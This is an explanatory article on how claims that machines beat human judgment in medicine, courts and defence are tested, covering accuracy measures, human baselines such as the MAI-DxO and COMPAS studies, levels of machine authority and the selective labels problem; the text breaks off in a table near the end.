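# How claims that machines outperform human judgment in high-stakes decisions are tested

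## What does it mean to say that a machine decides better than a person?

Hospitals, courts and armed forces use computers to help assess risk when deciding which patient to see first, which defendant to hold before trial or which radar track to treat as hostile. Researchers test these systems by comparing their output with the judgment of people who do the same work. As early as 1959, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed difficult diagnostic cases as the standard test for medical computing, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) recount in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Developers now often report that their systems outperform people, and institutions have to decide what those results justify letting the systems do.

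### The six parts of a comparative claim

A recent example is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a Microsoft system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who debate a case. Its developers published results in *Science* in October 2026, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, called it "more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases". *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) reports accuracy of 83.2% for the system and 36.1% for physicians on difficult published cases, and 80.3% and 46.8% on emergency department records.

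The gap is large, but the sentence alone is not enough for a hospital to act on. It does not specify the task, the people compared, the information each side had, the reference standard (whatever the scorers take as the correct answer), the measure, or the conditions of use. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the study, specifies all six.

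Nori and colleagues took 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gave the doctor or the machine two or three sentences about the patient, and let each ask questions and order tests before committing to one diagnosis. This is closer to practice than a multiple-choice exam, but diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often depend more on triage, immediate management and where to send the patient next than on diagnostic accuracy.

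The human baseline (the people a machine is compared with, and the information, tools and time they have) was 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. None took part as a specialist, although in practice a generalist might well refer such a case to one. Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be the better comparison.

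The doctors could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the cases and their answers are on the internet. In the 2026 results, the doctors who scored 36.1% could consult reference materials. Other conditions may have changed between the two versions, so the rise from 20% to 36% doesn't reliably measure the benefit of looking things up. But it shows how much a human baseline can change while the headline claim stays the same.

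The reference standard was the published diagnosis. A second language model judged whether each answer was close enough to it that treatment would stay largely the same. Doctors regraded 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the model was too strict. Few fields have a standard this firm. A bail court usually has to use rearrest as a proxy outcome, which is a recorded event used in place of the crime of real interest.

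Nori and colleagues measured the share of cases with a correct answer and, as a second score, the cost of tests. Every patient in the set was seriously ill, so the study could not measure false alarms, and a system that diagnosed a rare disease in everyone with a common cold would not have scored lower.

The conditions were a text chat with a simulated case file and no time limit. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the later simulation did not establish patient outcomes either, and a hospital study is only planned. This gap matters because, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes, a developer's evidence of general capability does not show whether a particular hospital's workflow preserves the conditions of the test.

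Stated in full, the 2025 claim is that MAI-DxO, working by text on hard published cases that all involved real disease, named the published diagnosis about four times as often as generalist doctors without reference works. That is still impressive, but much narrower than "better than doctors". Many claims are never stated this fully. *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, a 2024 comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, describes such claims as often short on specificity, context and empirical grounding.

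### Prediction and decision

A diagnosis, a risk score and a radar classification are all predictions, or estimates of how likely something is. A decision is a choice about what to do in response, and it depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced operation and a conservative one. Suppose the advanced operation brings a benefit B if the tumour is malignant and does a harm H if it is benign. If the probability of malignancy is p, the advanced operation is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H / (H + B). That cut-off is the threshold, the score above which someone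 acts on a case. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%, and the surgeon accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

Clinicians from different countries set the risk threshold for the advanced operation at between 5% and 40%. A clinician who chose 5% would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while one who chose 40% would accept only 1.5. A woman with a 20% risk would therefore get the advanced operation from one surgeon and the conservative one from another, even if both estimated her risk correctly. So a machine can predict better than a surgeon and still decide worse, if whoever set its threshold misjudged the harm of an unnecessary operation relative to a missed one.

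Courts face the same choice, with less agreement about how much harm each kind of error does. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, asks whether a 35% risk of reoffending should count as "high", which statistics cannot answer. Some tools are not tied to any decision. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, treats "predicts deterioration" as too vague a purpose, because a tool is not ready for practice until someone can explain what staff should do differently when they see its output.

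### The measures of accuracy

Most of the measures in this field are calculated from one small table. A machine might review 1,000 cases, of which 100 are true (such as patients with sepsis or hostile aircraft) and 900 are harmless. It flags 170 of the 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

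- The base rate is the share of true cases among all the cases judged: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the machine detects: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 90 of 900, or 10%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 80 of 170, or 47%.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the machine gets right, is 89% here. A machine that never flagged anything would score 90%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when true cases are uncommon. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 were true cases, the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would give 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 7%.

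All these figures are for a single threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Researchers can describe a score without choosing a threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold (the ROC curve) and reporting the area under the curve (the AUC). The AUC equals the probability that the score ranks a random true case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women.

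AUC depends only on how a tool ranks cases, so it carries no information about the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, estimates that for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of flags are correct when 50% of all cases are true cases, about 25% when 10% are, and about 10% when 3% are.

AUC also does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives many patients a 20% risk, about one in five of them has the disease. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining every ADNEX probability divided by 100. The ranking, and so the AUC, would stay the same, but following the model would mean advising against advanced surgery even for women who almost certainly had cancer.

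A higher AUC can also go with worse decisions when both models are well calibrated. Suppose two systems score the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are true cases. At a strict threshold, each raises 45 false alarms, and system A catches 60 true cases while system B catches 30. At a loose threshold, each raises 270 false alarms, and A catches 71 true cases while B catches 90. If straight lines join these points, A has an AUC of about 0.78 and B of about 0.82. But a hospital with the staff to follow up only about 100 flags would find some 60 true cases with A and fewer than 40 with B. AUC counts an algorithm's performance even at thresholds that nobody will ever use, a problem that *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) analyses for services with limited capacity. The ROC curves of A and B cross, which is common when researchers compare several classifiers, according to *Forks Over Knives*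 (2020), a paper on criminal justice risk tools.

Van Calster and colleagues reject the charge that AUC is misleading. They argue that it properly measures ranking and belongs in every report, but that no AUC value makes a model "useful". To judge usefulness, they recommend a measure such as net benefit, which is the number of true cases caught minus the number of false alarms, with each false alarm weighted by its relative harm. If a false alarm does one-ninth as much harm as catching a case does good, system A scores 60 − 45/9 = 55 at its better threshold and system B scores 90 − 270/9 = 60, so B is the better choice. If the two are weighted equally, A scores 60 − 45 = 15 at the strict threshold, and B does more harm than good at both thresholds. The dispute over AUC is thus mostly about wording, since both camps agree that choosing between the systems requires a judgment no ROC curve contains,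 about how much harm a false alarm does relative to the good of catching a case.

### Kinds of evidence

The weakest evidence comes from retrospective tests, in which researchers run the machine on past cases with known outcomes. Better tests use cases from a different time or place than the training data. The ADNEX developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested the model on women recruited from 2015 to 2019. Old records can still be missing outcomes because the human decision determined which ones were recorded, a problem known as selective labels.

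A head-to-head study gives the same cases to people and to the machine, as Nori and colleagues did. This adds a human baseline, though the people are usually working away from their normal surroundings and tools.

In a silent trial, the machine runs on live cases while researchers record its output and withhold it from those who decide. *The silent trial* reports one for a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by a blockage, in infants. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages had shifted, the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, and the images came in a new format. After corrections, the AUC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent-trial data. A head-to-head study on the old images could not have revealed these changes. A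 silent trial is not necessarily rigorous, however. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals deploy such systems, notes that silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance.

Since nobody acts on the output of a silent trial, it cannot show whether anyone fares better. To test that, researchers can run a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign patients or clinicians to groups with and without the machine and compare outcomes. Drugs are tested this way, and *AI as an intervention* proposes the same standard for clinical AI. Such a trial can show that access to the machine caused an average change of a certain size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that this result does not by itself extend to other populations, organisations or versions of the system. The restriction to one version is a serious limitation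 for software that its developer keeps updating.

In monitored use, an institution keeps measuring the machine's performance after adopting it. This picks up changes that a fixed-length trial misses, such as new kinds of patient, new software, and staff who have grown used to the machine. Monitored use comes last in the order because it covers real conditions over the longest time. Without a comparison group, though, it cannot separate the machine's effect from the effects of other changes, so it can supplement a randomised trial but not replace one. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

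### Levels of authority

Engineers have graded the authority of machines since Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles, a history that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) follows through to self-driving cars. Later scales are shorter. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses four levels, and a similar division fits hospitals, courts and weapons:

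- The machine advises. It shows a probability or a list of possibilities, and a person decides.
- The machine recommends a particular action, and nothing happens until a person approves.
- The machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time.
- The machine acts alone, and people can at most review the record afterwards.

Evidence for one level does not carry over to the next, because what is tested changes from a person working with a machine, at the first two levels, to the machine alone at the last. In an earlier experiment, whose results Brodeur and colleagues reuse, the language model GPT-4 alone earned a median of 92% of the available points on six diagnostic vignettes. Doctors with access to GPT-4 earned 76%, and doctors with conventional resources earned 74%. Access to the model left doctors well short of its own score, though with only six vignettes, the exact gap may not hold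 elsewhere.

A trial of a machine and a person working together also doesn't show how well the machine would decide alone. Suppose that a machine proposes the wrong urgency for 5 patients in 100, and that the nurse who must approve each proposal catches 4 of these errors. A trial of the two together would record 1 harmful error per 100 patients. If the hospital then dropped the approval step because of that result, all 5 errors would reach patients.

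A veto falls somewhere between, and its value depends on how much time the person has and what they can see. Even required approval can become meaningless when people stop paying attention, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists as an unsolved problem for systems that ask permission. A trial in which nurses read every case carefully is therefore weak evidence of how the system would work on a night shift when they click "accept" without reading.

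## What makes a head-to-head test between people and machines fair?

Researchers compared people with simple formulas long before anyone compared people with language models. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected the early results in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In what Meehl called clinical prediction, an expert considers what is known about a person and forms a judgment. In statistical prediction (also called mechanical or actuarial prediction), a fixed rule combines the facts, for instance by adding weighted scores, so the same facts always produce the same forecast.

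Meehl found 16 to 20 usable comparisons of statistical and expert forecasts, depending on how strictly he chose them, on questions such as who would do well at university and who would break parole. In all but one, the statistical forecasts were about as accurate as the experts' or more accurate. One of these studies, by the psychologist Theodore Sarbin, compared university counsellors with a formula that predicted first-year grades from a student's rank at school and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both, plus other test results and an interview, but did no better than the formula.

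### The evidence for formulas, and the objections

Two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, made Meehl's conclusion hard to dismiss. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical prediction was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinical prediction in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

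In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. In the studies that met their strictest criteria, statistical methods increased accuracy by 13%, enough to take a clinician from, say, 47 correct predictions in 100 to 53. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) report in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* that Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the statistical approach "clearly superior" for predicting violence and other criminal behaviour.

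This literature shows a smaller advantage for formulas than its reputation suggests. Formulas rarely lose to experts and often tie with them, and when they win, it is usually by a little. A tie still matters in practice, because running a formula costs far less than an expert's time. Formulas likely do well partly because they are consistent. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in a 1989 article in *Science* that people, unlike formulas, weigh the same evidence differently from one day to the next. They added that clinicians seldom learn how their predictions turned out and so have little chance to correct themselves.

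Critics objected that many of these contests gave the two sides unequal information. The psychologist Robert Holt complained in the 1950s that researchers often made clinicians predict unfamiliar outcomes from test scores, without the interviews on which they normally relied. If so, the studies did not test clinicians at their actual job. Grove and colleagues found that the formulas' advantage was larger in studies where clinicians had interviews, perhaps because a vivid conversation drew the clinicians' attention away from duller but more predictive facts. Ægisdóttir and colleagues, however, found that the size of the gap varied with the amount of information available to each side. The objection therefore fails as a general explanation of the results, but it can still apply to a particular study.

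Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. An expert can notice facts like this, which are too rare to be included in a fixed rule.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that experts identify too many cases as broken legs. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right, and that 10 of its 200 errors are true broken-leg cases. An expert overrides 60 predictions, including all 10 of those. The other 50 overrides are mistaken hunches, spread across cases where the formula is right about 80% of the time, so they make about 40 correct predictions wrong and correct about 10 errors by chance. The total drops from 800 to 780, even though the expert caught every broken leg. Overriding yes-or-no predictions raises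 accuracy only when the expert is right in more than half of the overrides, and here the expert was right in 20 of 60.

The reply depends on how often decisive facts turn up and how reliably experts recognise them, which will differ between a parole board and an emergency ward. It also leaves people with a good deal of work, because many of the formulas in these studies combined observations that a human had made and coded, such as a rating of a patient's symptoms. If a formula combines these observations better than an expert, it does not follow that the expert who made them is unnecessary.

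### Untrained people against a risk score

Studies of recidivism, or reoffending, show how strongly a test's design can affect its result. US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to score a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Dressel and Farid (2018) reported in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice.

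Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. After each description, the participant predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned at once whether the answer was right. The participants averaged 62% accuracy, and COMPAS scored 65%. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula with only two inputs, age and the number of previous convictions, performed about as well as COMPAS.

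This seemed to contradict half a century of results favouring statistics over human judgment. Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants saw only a handful of highly predictive facts, with nothing to distract from them. They also received feedback after every answer, which judges rarely do. And 48% of the defendants had been rearrested, so a participant who assumed that about half would reoffend had roughly the right base rate.

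To test these suspicions, Lin and colleagues ran four experiments in which 645 Mechanical Turk participants made 32,250 predictions. Participants gave a probability of rearrest instead of a yes or no, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a yes. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy and randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. One experiment repeated the original task. Another used the same 1,000 defendants but asked about rearrest for a violent crime, for which the base rate was only 11%.

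| Share of predictions that were correct | Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | Violent rearrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| People without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People with feedback (last 10 answers) | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Formula fitted by the researchers | 68% | 89% |
| Answering "no" every time | 52% | 89% |

The results in the left-hand column match the original finding almost exactly. In the right-hand column, people without feedback did 29 percentage points worse than COMPAS, and feedback removed most of that gap. The researchers had told every participant the base rate more than once, but those without feedback kept overestimating the risk.

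However, the last row of the table makes COMPAS's win much less impressive, because a rule that clears everybody also scores 89%. At a base rate of 11%, almost nobody's risk exceeds 50%, so a well-calibrated tool predicts "no" nearly every time and scores 89% without having to distinguish between defendants. This column mostly measures people's tendency to overestimate risk, which a court could partly correct by telling judges how often the people they considered dangerous went on to reoffend.

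Lin and colleagues also tested how well people could rank offenders by risk, using two further groups with scores on the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), another common risk tool. Some participants saw only a few basic facts about each person. Others read a fuller description based on the tool's ten factors, such as employment, drinking and the company a person kept. With only the basic facts, people without feedback ranked the cases about as well as a statistical model did. The fuller description improved the model's ranking but hardly changed theirs.

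In one of these groups, 9% of the offenders returned to prison. After reading the fuller descriptions, participants placed 58% of those who returned in the riskier half of their ranking, where random guessing would have placed 50%. The LSI-R placed 74% there and the researchers' own model 80%. In the other group, where 29% returned, the gap between people and the two tools was smaller: 57% for the participants, 62% for the LSI-R and 66% for the model. People's rankings were about as good as they had been without the extra facts. They failed to use those facts, much as Sarbin's counsellors had gained nothing from their interviews.

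Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results. But the two sets of numbers are compatible, because Lin and colleagues reproduced the 2018 result when they repeated its conditions. The two groups disagree about which conditions resemble a court. Lin and colleagues have the better case on feedback, because a judge may never learn what happened to a defendant. Neither experiment gave participants information much like a judge's. Every fact in the fuller descriptions was relevant and neatly phrased, while a judge also has to deal with lawyers' arguments, victims' statements and the defendant's manner. The participants in both studies were also members of the public. The experiments show which conditions help or hinder human prediction, but they can't show how COMPAS would fare against a judge.

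### A machine against doctors without books

The test of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's simulated panel of doctors, against human doctors raises the same problem, and the gap between the two is much larger. When Microsoft announced the system in June 2025, King and Nori (2025) wrote in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that its accuracy was up to 85%, "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians".

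In that comparison, Microsoft scored the machine on all 304 published cases, while the 21 doctors worked only on the 56 most recent, which the developers had kept hidden until the system was finished. This mismatch did not disadvantage the doctors, because the AI systems tended to score higher on those 56 cases than on the full set.

The 85.5% score came from one version of the system, the ensemble, which runs several simulated panels in parallel and has a further panel choose the final answer. It ordered tests worth an average of $7,184 per case, against $2,963 for the doctors. A version with a spending limit scored 79.9%, and its tests cost about $2,400 per case. Of these two, only the cheaper one beat the doctors on both accuracy and cost. Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 78.6% with a minimal prompt and no panel, though its tests cost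 $7,850 per case.

Most of the criticism concerned the conditions under which the doctors worked. Dominic Ng, a doctor whose posts New Savanna (2025) reproduced, called the comparison rigged because the doctors could not search the web, open a medical database, ask a colleague or call a specialist. He likened this to testing a chef who isn't allowed recipes. Nori and colleagues imposed the ban because the answers are online and some search engines add AI-written summaries. They wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, not that of a language model the doctors might consult.

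Those reasons justify keeping the answers from the doctors, but not keeping textbooks from them. A language model is trained on much of the medical literature, so a doctor working from memory is at a disadvantage. The pace may also have hurt the doctors. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case, even though the journal had chosen the cases for their difficulty.

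*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on October 22, 2026. This answers one complaint in *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025), that bold claims rested on research without peer review. The new version keeps the 304 journal cases and adds more typical ones from an emergency department. It also reports separate human baselines for the journal cases with and without reference works. EconoTimes gives the 2026 figures.

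| Cases | Human baseline | Machine | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 version | Generalists without references | 80–85.5% | 20% |
| Journal cases, 2026 version | Physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Journal cases, 2026 version | Physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency department cases, 2026 version | Physicians | 80% | 47% |

The 2026 figures give a better estimate of how much the ban lowered the doctors' scores. Doctors with reference works scored 14 percentage points higher than those without. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the critics were right that the original baseline understated what doctors can do, and it did so by a factor of about 1.6. But the ban accounts for only 14 points of a 61-point gap, and the machine still scored far higher than doctors who had reference works.

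On the emergency cases, the machine scored about 1.7 times as high as the doctors, compared with nearly four times as high on the journal cases when the doctors worked without references. The machine's accuracy was nearly the same on both sets, so the ratio shrank almost entirely because the doctors did better on more ordinary patients. The "four times as accurate" result mostly reflects how badly generalists do on some of the hardest published cases when they work alone and from memory.

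Microsoft still compared the machine with individual physicians, and as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out, these were not specialists working together on difficult cases. Whether that is unfair depends on where someone means to use the system. In a remote clinic with one general practitioner and no specialist nearby, a lone generalist with a textbook is the right comparison. A university hospital would refer a patient with a difficult case to a specialist or discuss the case in a team, and nobody has yet measured how the machine compares with either.

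### The choices behind every baseline

Several groups have written checklists to try to make such choices visible. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues published *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, which covers designing a human baseline, recruiting participants, running the test, and analysing and documenting the results. They applied it to 115 published human baselines and found shortcomings in how they were built and reported. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Developers following it should report how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human and machine tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be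 inappropriate or infeasible.

Few studies meet even these modest requirements. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 gave any human baseline. Of those, one stated the screen resolution and one stated how long people had to answer. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether the model was compared with people who had a minute for each image or only a second.

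Even with full reporting, researchers have to decide which human score to compare with the machine's. In Dressel and Farid's study, the average participant scored 62%, below the 65% of COMPAS. But 20 people had judged each defendant, and the majority answer in each group was right 67% of the time. The same answers therefore score below COMPAS or above it, depending on whether researchers average the scores or pool the votes. Pooling helps only to the extent that people make different mistakes. If the 20 had erred independently, their majority would have been right more than 80% of the time. Because they all saw the same few facts, they mostly misjudged the same defendants.

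Comparing a machine with the highest-scoring person can mislead, because the top score in any group is partly luck. Each doctor in the 2025 MAI-DxO study completed about 36 cases. If all 21 doctors had a true accuracy of 20%, chance alone would probably have lifted the highest score to around 33%. The actual highest score was 41%, so some of these doctors really were better than others, though probably by less than the scores suggest. To find out how good the best doctor is, researchers would have to pick that doctor using one set of cases and test them on another.

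These problems are worse when the human group is small. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient, compared 11 language models with three physicians. The physicians averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points, a range that includes the scores of eight of the 11 models. The best model scored 62%, but three doctors who differ this much are too small a sample to show whether it is better than doctors in general.

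The people in the test should also resemble the people whose work the machine would take over or assist. Online volunteers are cheap to recruit by the hundred and suit an experiment on how feedback affects judgment, but they can't stand in for probation officers. Even among professionals, experience varies so much that a single average may not represent any of them. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* addresses this by using two groups. One contained four board-certified doctors at a German university hospital who had practised for 7 to 11 years. The other contained six doctors, ranging from a newly qualified resident to a cancer specialist with 15 years' experience. All ten worked under the same conditions as the machine. Because the groups have separate scores, a hospital can compare the machine with the staff it has on duty.

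Identical conditions can still be unfair. In the MAI-DxO study, doctors and the machine used the same text chat, in which a second language model answered their questions from the case file. This format suits a language model, but it prevents a doctor from seeing how ill the patient looks or pressing on the abdomen. Equal conditions isolate the skill of reasoning from written facts, which helps show what the machine can do. But a hospital choosing between the two needs each tested with whatever it would have on the ward, including books, colleagues and the patient in the room.

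Finally, graders ideally shouldn't know whether an answer came from a person or a machine. If they expect the machine to excel, or resent it, that may affect how they read an ambiguous answer. Removing names isn't always enough, because long, evenly phrased answers can reveal that a language model wrote them, so researchers may need to put all the answers into a common format first. The same graders should also mark both sides, which is impossible when researchers take the human scores from older publications. According to allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, five of the six experiments in the 2026 *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues used such scores, which came from different cases as well as different graders.

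When a machine marks the answers, its independence from the system being tested also matters. The judge in the 2025 MAI-DxO study ran on o3, the same model that produced the answers behind the system's headline results, and a model might give higher marks to answers that resemble its own. Doctors who regraded a sample found little sign of this, because they mostly thought the judge was too strict. But those doctors worked for Microsoft, and an outside panel that didn't know the source of each answer would be a stronger check.

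## How can a machine be scored when the human decision hid the outcome?

A published medical case comes with its diagnosis, so a grader can mark any answer to it. Court records are less complete, because a court learns whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases that person before trial. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Lenders face it with applicants they refuse, hospitals with patients they don't test, and armed forces with air strikes after which nobody establishes who died.

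Researchers can't avoid the problem by testing a machine only on the defendants whom judges released. Those defendants are not a random sample, and much of the promised benefit comes from releasing people whom judges now jail.

### A worked example

Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants, release 600 and jail 400. Of the 600, 120 fail to appear in court, a failure rate of 20%. An algorithm scores the same 1,000 people and would also release 600, so it would need no extra jail cells. The judges released 480 of the 600 people the algorithm would release and jailed the other 120. Of those 480, 60 failed to appear.

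If all 120 would have come back to court, the algorithm's failure rate is 60 out of 600, or 10%. If none would have, it is 180 out of 600, or 30%. The records are consistent with any rate from 10% to 30%. The algorithm beats the judges only if fewer than 60 of the 120 would have failed to come back.

The algorithm would also have jailed 120 people whom the judges released, 60 of whom failed to appear. In their place, it would have released 120 people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how many of those would have failed to appear. The judges may have had good reasons for jailing them that the data do not include, so the 12.5% failure rate among the 480 does not guarantee that this group's rate would be below 50%.

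In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) calls the cases that the human refused and the machine would accept an "ambiguous set". The larger this set is, the wider the range. If the algorithm and the judges had disagreed about only 30 of the algorithm's releases, the range would be 5 percentage points wide instead of 20. An algorithm is therefore harder to score the more it departs from the judges' decisions, which it must do to bring large gains.

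The problem also affects only one kind of disagreement between human and machine. D'Amour once advised a company that made very small loans and wanted to compare an algorithm with its loan officers. If the officers had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, he could check the repayment records to see whether the borrower had defaulted. He had no such records for loans that only the algorithm would have approved, because those loans were never made.

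### Treating equal scores as equal risk

The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores. Suppose released defendants with the same scores as the 120 failed to appear 15% of the time. Then 18 of the 120 would have failed to appear, and the algorithm's failure rate would be 78 out of 600, or 13%, well below the judges' 20%.

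This calculation assumes that, among people with the same score, the judge's decision carries no further information about risk. It therefore excludes one of the human skills the comparison is supposed to measure, the ability to use facts that the score leaves out. For example, a judge may notice that a defendant is drunk, or hear a sister promise to drive him to court. If judges use such facts well, the people they jail are riskier than released people with the same scores, and the calculation makes the algorithm look better than it is.

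The assumption is more believable when researchers have the same documents as the judge. *Triage Score* (2026) defends it on the grounds that its data include the affidavits describing each arrest and everything else available to the judges. This defence is weaker in courts where judges learn a lot from questioning defendants in person.

The method also works only if judges release some defendants of every kind. If judges always jail people with a certain record, there are no similar released defendants to compare them with. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from experts' decisions in cases where the experts consistently agree, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. They acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias. Their proposal may help build a useful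 tool, but it can't test whether the tool outperforms the experts, because it assumes the experts are right wherever they consistently agree.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the differences between judges. Some courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release many more defendants than others do, which reveals outcomes that stricter judges would have hidden by detaining those defendants.

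Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of them fail to appear. A lenient judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 200 fail to appear. The researchers take the 800 whom the lenient judge released and count as jailed the 200 to whom the algorithm gave the highest risk scores. The outcomes of the remaining 600 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 90 of them failed to appear, the failure rate is 15%, compared with 20% for the strict judge at the same release rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction because it shrinks the lenient judge's list of releases.

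Contraction depends on cases being assigned to judges at random. If the lenient judge handles mostly petty cases, the two groups of defendants differ from the start. The method also tests the lenient judge and the algorithm in combination, because the judge has already detained 200 people. If the algorithm had chosen from all 1,000 defendants, it might have released, say, 40 of those 200. Their outcomes are unknown, so its own failure rate could only be narrowed to a range about 7 points wide (40 out of 600). That is still much narrower than the 20 points in the first example.

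*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges in New York City, partly by using the chance assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In a city that jailed 400 of every 1,000 defendants, a 41.9% reduction would mean jailing about 232.

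These figures are among the most striking in favour of machine decisions, but they are projections from past records, and no court released anyone on the algorithm's advice. They also depend on assumptions about judges. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the decisions of all judges, which requires assuming that judges have the same aims and equally good private information. If lenient judges are better at recognising reliable defendants, an algorithm that starts from their releases benefits from their skill. Its apparent advantage over strict judges might then come mainly from the lenient judges' skill. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) summarises the evidence from contraction more cautiously, as showing that algorithms can outperform some judges.

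### Setting limits on the unknown

Researchers can also keep the range and see how far a reasonable assumption narrows it. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general method for this. The researcher states how different jailed and released people with the same recorded characteristics could be, rather than assuming they are alike. The method then gives the best and worst performance consistent with the data and that limit.

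In the first example, released defendants with the same scores as the 120 failed 15% of the time. A researcher might assume that the judges used private information to jail defendants who were up to 20 percentage points riskier than these released defendants, in which case between 15% and 35% of those jailed would have failed.

| Assumption about the 120 jailed defendants | How many would have failed | Algorithm's failure rate (judges: 20%) |
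|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 120 | 10% to 30% |
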